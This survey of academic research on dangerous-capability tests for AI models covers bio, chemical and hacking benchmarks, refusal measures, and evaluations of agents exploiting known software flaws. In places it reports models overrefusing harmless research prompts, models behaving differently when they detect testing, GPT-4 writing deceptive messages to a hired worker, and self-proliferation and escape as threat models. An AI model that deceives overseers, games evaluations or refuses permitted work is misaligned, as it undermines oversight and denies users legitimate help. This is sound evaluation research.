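# Academic Research on the Dangerous Capabilities of AI Models and Agents

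## What dangerous-capability research is and how universities took it up

Dangerous-capability research measures whether AI models can do things that would cause or enable severe harm. The abilities that get the most attention are helping with biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computers, and acting for long periods without supervision. Researchers give a model questions or tasks, score the results, and use the scores to argue about how much risk the model poses. Most of the work concerns large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to write text and code. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. AI companies and nonprofits close to them led the early work in 2023. University groups began publishing their own tests in 2024, and some companies now report results on those tests when they release a model.

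Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper concerns harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or the outbreak of a war between states, and it lists nine dangerous capabilities. Several are offensive skills, such as hacking, manipulation and acquiring weapons. Others would help an AI system escape human control. Self-proliferation, for example, means breaking out of the environment where the model runs, earning money and using it to run more AI systems. A model with situational awareness knows that it is a model and can tell whether people are testing it or using it for real. The list leaves out web browsing and reading comprehension, which are useful for almost everything, even though many attacks would need them.

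Later lists differ. *PropensityBench* (2025) covers four areas: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers seven, including collusion and uncontrolled AI research. Researchers choose what to list by judging which harms are plausible, and they cannot settle that question by measurement.

### From a threat to a score

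Every dangerous-capability test rests on a chain of reasoning, stated or not. It starts with a threat, which specifies who does what harm and how. The researcher then works out which ability the harm requires and chooses a measurable task to stand in for it, since nobody can let a model attack a real hospital to see whether the attack works. Running the model on this task gives a score. The final step is a judgement about risk, based on the score and many other considerations.

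The task used in a test is often very different from the threat it stands in for. To study manipulation, Google DeepMind built a game called Make-me-say, in which the model has to steer a conversation until a person who does not know the aim says a particular word. Winning clearly takes some skill at steering people, but no number of wins can show whether the same skill would get an engineer to hand over a password.

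Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) illustrates the whole chain, from a threat to a conclusion about risk. The threat is a model that deceives its overseers, which would require it to act undetected and understand its own situation. Google therefore gave Gemini 2.5 Pro five stealth challenges and eleven situational-awareness challenges, and the model solved two of each. Google compares such results with internal alert thresholds, which it sets well below its "critical capability levels", the points at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached these levels in any area, and Google concluded that the model was unlikely to pose such a risk.

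That argument depends mostly on its last step, which treats a count of two out of eleven as reassuring. This step assumes that the eleven challenges resemble what a deceptive model would actually have to do, and that the threshold is in the right place. An outsider can accept the count and still reject the conclusion.

The earlier steps can fail too. Shevlane and colleagues warn that nobody can anticipate every route to disaster, so the list of threats may omit the most important one. They also expect the riskiest cases to combine several dangerous capabilities, while a typical test isolates one. A model also doesn't need every skill itself, because the user, hired workers or another AI system can supply the missing ones. A model that fails a test of one ability may therefore still provide what someone needs to cause harm.

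### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Capability is what a model can do under the best conditions anyone can arrange. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the option. Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account.

People often confuse what a model can do with what it does in practice, and this can lead them to misread results. When a chatbot declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, a safeguard has worked, but the model may still contain the information. A commercial chatbot's low score on weapons questions could therefore reflect either a lack of knowledge or refusals, and a paper that reports only the score doesn't show which. How well researchers can tell the two apart depends on how much access they have to the model. Conversely, a model that breaks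 into a test server when instructed to may never do anything similar unprompted.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends of its own. This deliberately pessimistic rule explains why so much of the field concentrates on capability. Safeguards can fail. For example, if a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, a user can remove its refusals by training it a little further, and the company's account checks no longer apply.

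Propensity is the hardest of the three to measure. A capability test needs only one clear success, but a claim that a model behaves well has to hold in settings the tester never tried. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model may say it doesn't object to being shut down, but this is no evidence of how it would behave if it had a convincing chance to prevent the shutdown. *PropensityBench* is one attempt to test propensity directly, in the same areas where other researchers test capability.

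### What a score can rule out

If a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task, unless the answers leaked or the scoring was faulty. A failure shows only that the model did not complete the task with the prompts, tools and budget used. A team's best result is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability.

How far a test score falls below what a model can do depends on elicitation, the effort put into bringing out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or extra training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step could raise performance significantly. Elicitation also matters for agents, which are language models that act in repeated steps through tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent's score depends partly on its scaffold, the software that supplies the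 tools, the memory and the loop in which it acts.

As of 2026, no existing test is enough to rule out a given harmful ability. Several leading developers say their own evaluations no longer let them exclude a high risk of biological or cyber misuse. This does not show that a novice with the model can build a weapon, but it is a large change from the Gemini 2.5 report, which placed every area below the threshold.

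Evaluations are less reliable when models can tell they are being tested. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model with situational awareness could deliberately behave well during an evaluation, and some frontier models now do recognise tests and act differently in them. Shevlane and colleagues also worried about overtrust, in which a clean result gives a company false confidence and it releases a risky model. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and there has been little reason since to revise that view.

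### From company proposals to university benchmarks

AI companies and groups close to them ran the first tests. Before the wider release of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested both models for self-proliferation. In one trial the team used GPT-4 to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and its outside testers also examined GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

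The 2023 proposal had similar origins. Of its 21 authors, 13 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four gave a university as their main affiliation. The proposal called on developers to test their own models, give outside researchers access, and submit to independent audits. It described the outside research and audits as under-developed, and argued that frontier developers had a special responsibility to support the work because they had the models and the money.

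In 2024 Mary Phuong, one of those authors, and colleagues ran a set of such tests on Google's Gemini models. *ANCHOR* (2026), which includes a short history of the field, lists the areas tested as persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Other researchers studied whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves without help.

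Universities entered the field mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let anyone compare models. Benchmarks suit universities because a university laboratory can build one without a company's permission, run it on any model that is for sale, and publish it. Cybench, published in 2024, presented its 40 tasks from hacking competitions as a measure of risk as well as skill.

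The companies then began using the university tests. Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report that *CyberGym*, their hacking benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, is used in the system cards of Claude and of the Chinese models Kimi and GLM. The choices a few academics made about tasks and scoring now feed into these companies' risk judgements.

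### How fast the field has grown

The best available count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It used a language model to sort papers by subject based on their titles and abstracts, covering all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019.

| Year | Safety's share | AI safety papers among all accepted |
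|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The figure jumped between 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 figure already exceeds that of 2025 with one of the three conferences still to come. Some of the rise may be due to researchers starting to describe the same work as safety research, since the papers are classified only by title and abstract.

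Few of the 2,328 safety papers are about dangerous-capability tests. The classifier put 55 in that category, about 2.4%, and another three under biological risk, compared with 657 under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The count of 55 surely understates the field, because the post leaves out workshop papers, preprints and reports, where much safety work appears. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists almost as many papers in one annual review as the conferences accepted in eight years, with 34 under capability tests, 13 under autonomy tests and 6 under tests of weapons knowledge.

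Much larger numbers are in circulation, but they cover broader fields and give little indication of how many people test models for dangerous abilities. ETO's *AI safety*, a count by the Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 11,829 articles from the United States between 2019 and 2024, a 21% share, which implies a world total of about 56,000. Its definition evidently extends well beyond frontier models, since the German engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten firms with the most articles. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439 on generative AI.

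### Where the work appears

Benchmarks used to be hard to publish because machine-learning conferences mostly favored new algorithms. NeurIPS opened a separate Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021. It reported that submissions to the track roughly doubled every year through 2024 and then levelled off, with 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. These totals cover every kind of machine learning, and hazard tests are an unknown, probably small, share.

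For 2026 the organisers renamed it the Evaluations & Datasets Track. NeurIPS also now defines evaluation to include auditing, user studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and it welcomes papers that only show where an existing test fails. It invites work on saturation, which occurs when top scores are so high that a benchmark no longer separates models. The call for papers also requires authors to make their datasets and code public before final publication, which is difficult for researchers whose datasets are lists of hazardous questions.

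According to its October newsletter, NeurIPS (2026) meets in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with satellite meetings in Atlanta and Paris from 9 to 13 December. Workshops, which take shorter and more tentative papers, run on the last two days at each site. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops from 454 valid proposals.

Governments and small specialist meetings also play a part. UK AISI's *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) announced ten papers from the British government's AI Security Institute for the 2025 conference and a full-day workshop with the Eval Eval Coalition. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* lists the third Technical AI Safety Conference, a free one-day event in Oxford on 14 May 2026, organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the company Noeon Research.

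### Who does the work and who pays

The answer to the first question depends on how one counts. The LessWrong post assigns each safety paper to the organisation that seems to have led it. On that measure the top three are MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with mentors (48 papers), the Quebec institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Counting every author's affiliation instead puts the companies well ahead: Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Company researchers often co-author or mentor work that somebody else leads. "Academic" in this field therefore often means a mixed team, and a reader who cares about independence has to check the author list. (The authors admit that their method was generous to Mila.)

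Universities and public institutes fill the top places in ETO's broader count. Carnegie Mellon University is first with 646 articles, and Tsinghua University in Beijing is second with 588. China's output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States.

Open Philanthropy is by far the most frequently acknowledged philanthropic funder. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers, while the Long-Term Future Fund gets 10 mentions and the Future of Life Institute 8. But only about 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had any detectable link to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list, and the share fell from 5 of 9 papers (56%) in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The post calls this a slight decline, which understates the drop, though nine papers are too few to give a reliable starting point. Most of the growth has come from researchers with no visible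 tie to the specialist funders. Ordinary university salaries and government science grants presumably pay for much of their work, and a search for safety funders would miss both.

These figures cover all safety research, and testing frontier agents costs more than much of it. The *CyberGym* evaluation used over $40,000 of model access and 1,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors.

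## Tests of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry

The simplest way to estimate whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon is to test it on what that person would need to know. A model with a very low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but a high score is harder to interpret because the model may still be unable to combine what it knows into the long series of steps that a weapon requires.

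### Multiple-choice tests and the correction for guessing

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out this reasoning in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The set cost over $200,000 to develop.

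WMDP's questions are based on what an attacker would have to know at each stage of an attack. They cover neighbouring topics, earlier steps or single components rather than the hazardous knowledge itself, because a public list of truly hazardous questions would help attackers. WMDP therefore uses milder knowledge as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, which is itself a proxy for the ability to do harm.

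Li and colleagues checked the first of these substitutions. They had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two open-weight models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions. The scores remained similar after the researchers applied unlearning, further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. This is decent evidence, though it comes from only two models, both small by current standards. It does not show whether a model that knows the answers could help anyone build something.

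Raw multiple-choice scores also overstate what weak models know, since random guessing among four options gets 25% on average. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share *k* of the answers, its expected score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25, so *k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75. A score of 55% therefore gives *k* = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 40%, which is 40% of the way from pure guessing to a perfect score.

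The correction can change how a result looks. Unlearning took Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP's biology questions, so it seems to have kept almost half of its score. After correction the fall is from 54% to about 6%, and nearly all the knowledge that the test could detect had gone. (Some harmless knowledge went too: the model also did much worse on introductory virology.)

The formula's assumption is crude, because models often know something about a question without knowing the answer. A model that always rules out two of the four options and then guesses will score 50%. For that score, the formula gives 33% of answers known, although the model knows none of them.

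The research organisation FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, another 2024 benchmark. Its tasks include searching the literature, understanding laboratory protocols, reading figures and manipulating DNA sequences. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) points out that LAB-Bench is designed to measure scientific usefulness as well as risk. A higher score means a model is more useful to most biologists, but it is evidence of danger only when someone specifies a threat that depends on the same skills.

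### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Experts wrote its troubleshooting questions, in which a procedure with a virus has gone wrong and the test-taker has to work out why or what to do next. These questions are closer than factual ones to what a struggling laboratory worker would ask a chatbot. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, meaning people usually learn it through practice and seldom write it down.

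Guessing rarely works because test-takers may select several answers to a question and have to match the full set of correct ones. If a question had five statements, there would be 31 possible selections, and a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial in which novices with ordinary internet access scored only 5.1%.

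Virologists correctly answered 22.1% of questions within their own areas of expertise, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8% (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists in their own sub-areas, while other frontier models of the time ranged from the 61st to the 89th percentile.

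The model scored twice as high as the experts, but all-or-nothing marking magnifies small differences in accuracy. Suppose again that each question has five statements, and that a person judges each one correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others. That person gets 0.74⁵, or 22%, of whole questions right. Raising the accuracy on single statements to 85% gives 44%. The model's advantage over the virologists may therefore be real and consistent but much less than twofold in practice. The model also got more than half of the questions wrong, which matters a great deal if the person asking cannot tell good advice from bad.

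### Laboratory work on a computer

A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to do the work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests some of this ability by giving agents three tasks that biologists do on a computer. Most of the team is from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. AI companies already report results on these tasks when they release models.

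In Fragment Design, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that join into a given longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program for a laboratory robot to join the pieces. Both tasks are routine in research. In the third task, Screening Evasion, the agent has to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The researchers worded the prompt to conceal this malicious purpose, but several OpenAI and Anthropic models noticed the potential for misuse and refused. The three tasks correspond to some of the many steps on a route to obtaining a hazardous sequence.

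Agents had a command line, Python and, for two of the tasks, web search. Each model attempted each task ten times, and software scored each submission against fixed criteria, giving partial credit. For comparison, the researchers hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory cloning or molecular biology, and at least two years of experience with Python. These experts had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each task they finished, and could not use AI. They spent 175 hours in total.

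| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | over 90% refused | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | all refused | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | all refused | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | all refused | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
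| Average expert | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

*The model refused at least half of the samples. Scores leave out refusals.

Liu and colleagues conclude that every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. For Screening Evasion, this conclusion can only apply to the four models with a usable score. Of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview beat all 13 experts and Claude Sonnet 4 scored at the 54th percentile. Models did worst on Screening Evasion, which has no published method, and best where good documentation exists.

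The expert baseline is weaker than it looks. On Fragment Design, the average of 0.33 and the published percentiles imply that about seven of the 12 experts scored at or near zero, while the other five scored 0.75 or more. Beating the median expert therefore meant beating a submission that had failed completely. Liu and colleagues suspect that their format held people back, and several submissions contained coding errors. A working biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool rather than write a program from scratch. The results show that agents do these tasks well when they are posed as code, and better than many qualified people working under the same constraint. How agents compare with an expert using familiar tools is an open question.

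The researchers also tested one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a robot to join DNA using a standard commercial kit, while a human assistant supplied photographs of the equipment, loaded the programs and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The success rate was higher than in simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning errors until the program ran, whereas agents working alone did not always check their work. Three successes with a harmless kit are a small sample, but they show that a good score on this task can carry over to real laboratory work.

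### Why refusal needs a separate score

Half of the models in the Screening Evasion column have no score because they refused nearly everything. Leaving refusals out, as Liu and colleagues did, is the right choice for measuring ability, but it doesn't show what an ordinary user would get. Counting refusals as failures would be worse. If one model refused 90 of 100 hazardous tasks and completed the other ten, and a second attempted all 100 and completed ten, both would score 10%, though the first might complete every task if somebody got around its safeguards and the second could not.

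Even a separate refusal rate is ambiguous, because a model can refuse the wrong things. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three prompts. Each set repeats one protein-design task with a harmless protein, a riskier one, and one that is a toxin or comes from a tightly regulated organism. They also wrote 15 clearly harmful prompts. Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20 both refused all 15 every time, but Kimi also refused 91% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3% for Grok, according to the company's *RefusalBench* leaderboard. Kimi had the highest overall refusal rate of the 19 models, which makes it look the most careful even though it refused harmless prompts almost as often as clearly harmful ones.

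Weidener and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called Youden's *J*, which here is the refusal rate on the riskiest third of the prompts minus the rate on the harmless third. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero. Grok came first with 0.787, although it was seventh by overall refusal rate. This measure is an improvement, but the riskiest prompts still describe legitimate research, such as designing a protein that binds to a toxin, and it is debatable whether a good model should refuse them.

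In BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues measure separately how often models answer prompts they should refuse and how often they refuse prompts they should answer. Specialists with PhDs wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse when the user is a member of the public and 144 that it should answer. The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the first group. Most models answered over 98% of the second group, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The prompts it wrongly refused clustered in topics close to the boundary between the two groups, such as general questions about virology or biosafety.

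Refusal scores, unlike ability scores, can also go out of date when a company changes the filters around a model. When the BioTIER team repeated the test on four models in July 2026, some weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Nearly all of Gemini's later refusals came from a filter outside the model, which had accounted for none of the earlier ones. Its higher rate therefore reflects a change to the product and is not evidence of a change in what the model knows.

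*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents. It combines 61 routine tasks from published research with 46 fictional ones that hide a hazard in an attached file. A routine task might mention a toxin by name because it involves work towards an antivenom. A hazardous task might be an innocent-sounding request to produce a protein that proves toxic on inspection. Across 16 combinations of model and scaffold, agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

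Most of these refusals came from company filters that acted before the agent had looked at the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Filters that react to words will stop the antivenom researcher and miss the disguised toxin. The results for hazardous tasks are also hard to interpret, because an agent has to be good at biology to notice that there is anything to refuse. A low refusal rate could mean that the agent was too permissive or that it failed to detect the hazard. When Wintermute and colleagues asked agents directly whether a task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, up from 13%. This gain is slight and comes from a small number of unblocked runs.

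Counting refusals also treats every answer as equally harmful. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) grades responses on four levels: refusal, general concepts, partial technical detail and a complete procedure. It tested five systems with 480 prompts designed to get past safeguards. The share of responses with at least partial technical detail ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 64.0% for Qwen 3.7 Max, but every system gave complete procedures in less than 6% of responses. Neither BioDisclose nor BioTIER measures whether answers are correct, so a model that gives wrong instructions looks as dangerous on these tests as one that gives correct ones.

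DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, measures both accuracy and refusal on 600 questions that could each serve legitimate research or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISSI, a US government centre for AI standards. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports an average accuracy of about 50% across more than 30 models and about 67% for the best model, compared with roughly 32% for chemistry graduates working without AI. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use but answered it anyway, and their ratings of how serious the risk was matched experts' ratings poorly. Whether a model recognised the risk was only weakly related to whether it refused, so training a model to spot dangerous chemistry would not be enough to make it decline.

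### Whether scores predict success in a laboratory

The main objection to this approach is that almost all of these scores come from text and code, while making a weapon takes physical work. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from a laboratory trial in which access to AI did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) offers an explanation. Experts wrote the questions in VCT and LAB-Bench in technical language. An expert user can ask an equally precise question, fit the answer into existing work and notice when it is wrong, while a novice may not know what to ask. High scores may therefore indicate how useful a model is to experts, though people often cite them as evidence about novices.

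*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warns governments against mandating assessments that lack a sound theoretical basis. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests that AI companies run. They found that public benchmarks saturate quickly and that it is unclear what this implies about real risk. They also concluded that existing evaluations do not fully answer the most sceptical positions.

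SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends tests of models but accepts that trials with people would be the strongest evidence. It claims only that the tests have a specific and important place below such trials. SecureBio builds tests of this kind, so it has a stake in how they are valued. The practical case for them is strong. Marshall and colleagues note that trials with people are expensive, slow and ethically constrained. The trial of mid-2025 models appeared in February 2026, whereas a benchmark can produce a score within days of a model's release.

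A second reply is that some written tests are much closer to laboratory work than others. *AI and biological risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Epoch AI, the research group that published Ho and Berg's article, considers VCT substantially more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets tacit knowledge. This ranking is persuasive, but the problem remains because a VCT question already contains an expert's description of what went wrong, and a novice in the laboratory would have to come up with that description before asking for help.

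Researchers also disagree about how high the physical barrier is. Chan and colleagues cite one analysis according to which the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated, but they read the evidence as showing that AI currently helps much more with digital tasks than with physical ones. The robot experiment in ABC-Bench suggests that automation could narrow this difference, at least for procedures that a machine can perform from start to finish.

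The objection undermines the common inference that a high score means an amateur could build a weapon. It does much less damage to the inference that a model with a very low score is unlikely to be of much help, but this safer inference is of little use for frontier models, which no longer get low scores. Better tests would have to separate the stages of the work. Chan and colleagues want separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure, with results for users at different levels of expertise. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher similarly wants each test to measure one specific capability. Written tests can cover the first three stages on Chan and colleagues' list reasonably well, but physical execution has to be observed in a laboratory.

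## Hacking tests built from competitions, bounties and known software flaws

A hacking test can include the attack itself because the attack happens on a computer, whereas a biology test on a computer leaves out the laboratory work. Researchers copy software with a known flaw, run the copy on an isolated machine and let an agent try to break in. Security specialists call the flaw a vulnerability and call a working attack that uses it an exploit.

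### The Illinois demonstrations

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of 15 flaws in open-source software. Fourteen of the flaws came from the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). All 15 were "one-day" flaws, which are publicly known but not yet fixed on some systems. The agent had a browser, a terminal, web search and the catalogue's description of the flaw. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws. Two open-source scanning tools also exploited none, but that comparison means little because the scanners do not carry out exploits on their own and could not run on several of the flaws.

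The 87% success rate means that the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Repetition accounts for most of the difference. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance, five attempts would succeed at least once on 92% of the flaws (1 − 0.6⁵). The higher figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can retry cheaply and without being noticed. Retrying was cheap, at an average of $3.52 a run.

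The result also depended heavily on the description. Without it, the agent exploited one flaw out of 15. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them, so the description seems to have helped with more than finding the flaw.

Security researcher Chris Rohlf disputed the conclusion within weeks in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024), which examined how the group had put its data together. Rohlf pointed out that the 15 flaws were a very small subset of the catalogue, which gains thousands of entries a year. The group had also kept only flaws in open-source software that it could reproduce. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, 13 successes would be consistent with a true success rate from about 62% to 96%.

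Rohlf also objected that the group had not released its prompts, as the trade publication The Stack reported. Fang and colleagues withheld the prompt from the public paper for ethical reasons and offered it on request. They also judged success by hand, which makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the agent's success, since it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. But it could search the web and may have found instructions that others had published.

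The group's next paper tested a team of agents without giving them descriptions of the flaws. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, claims that the team succeeded on real flaws the agents did not know about beforehand. Single agents performed poorly on such flaws, according to the abstract, because they struggled to explore many possibilities and plan far ahead. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the earlier paper's 87% figure in a passage that mentions neither the 15 flaws nor the five attempts.

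### How a sealed test works

Later benchmarks scored agents automatically instead of by hand, and most published their tasks. They run the target software in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that researchers can discard and recreate in exactly the same state. The agent usually works in another container, connected to the first by a private network.

The agent then receives a task, which is a short text that names the target and the goal, often with some files. Many of these tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players prove they have broken into something by retrieving a hidden string called the flag. In one task, the agent gets the source code of a login page, which contains a dummy flag. The real flag is on the server, so the agent can't find it by reading the files.

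After that the agent acts in a loop. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, write the loop as three operations at each step *t*:

- (*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = Act(*m*ₜ)
- (*s*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = Execute(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)
- *m*ₜ₊₁ = Update(*m*ₜ, *r*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The model reads its memory *m* and writes a response *r*, which contains an action *a*, normally a terminal command. The scaffold runs the command, which changes the containers' state *s* and produces an output *o*. It then adds the response and the output to the memory. Cybench's standard agent kept only the original prompt and its last three steps in memory, so a finding from a few minutes earlier could be lost unless the model kept notes.

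Benchmarks limit how many steps an agent can take before its run ends. Cybench allowed 15 steps for a whole task and tightly limited how much text the model could read and write at each step. Other benchmarks allow 30, 50 or 100 steps. These limits keep the cost down, but an agent may be on the right track when it runs out of steps.

Finally, a program checks the result, which for a competition task only requires comparing strings. Cybench also includes a working solution for every task, which the researchers run automatically to confirm that the task still works. Even so, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its own Cybench runs had marked some correct submissions as wrong, so its newer figures may not match those it published before.

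### Competition puzzles

Cybench, from Stanford University, has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), forensics, exploitation and a miscellaneous category. The benchmark's most useful feature is its human comparison, the time the first team took to solve each task in the original competition. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They come from the fastest of many teams, so an ordinary professional would usually need longer.

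At launch, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%) with one attempt at each. The time the fastest team took to solve a task predicted very well whether models could solve it. Models solved 73% of the tasks with times of up to 11 minutes at least once, and without help they solved none that had taken longer.

Zhang and colleagues also divided each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead towards the flag, such as which file contains the flaw. Subtasks give partial credit and show where an agent gets stuck. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the subtasks but completed only 10% of the tasks without their guidance, so it could evidently follow much of the reasoning once someone had broken the problem into pieces. Changing the scaffold affected models differently. With three attempts per task, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success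 rate from 17.5% to 20% and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5% to 10%. There were only 40 tasks, however, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain represents one additional task.

*NYU CTF Bench*, from New York University, is larger. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) started with 568 challenges from the university's annual student and professional competition and confirmed that 200 of them, from 2017 to 2023, still worked. Of these, 103 are in cryptography or reverse engineering and 19 are in web security, which matters a great deal in practice. The competition's organisers had rated the difficulty of each challenge in advance, on a scale from 1 to 500 points.

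Zhang and colleagues criticise this scale as subjective, and judge that one task rated at the maximum difficulty is comparable to a Cybench task that took the first team to solve it 45 minutes. They also find it suspicious that, in the New York data, a version of Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored zero on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. One would expect this pattern if the model had seen solutions to the older puzzles, although each year's finals contain few tasks and the 2023 set may have been harder.

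A more basic limitation of competition tasks is that each is designed to be solvable, usually around a single skill. Players know there is something to find, which they can't assume with real software.

### Flaws in real web applications

The Illinois group later built a benchmark that addressed several objections to its earlier work. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) considered every catalogue entry published between 1 May and 14 June 2024, and kept 40 flaws that they could reproduce, all in free, open-source web applications and all rated "critical" in severity. Setting up each one took between 5 and 24 hours of work.

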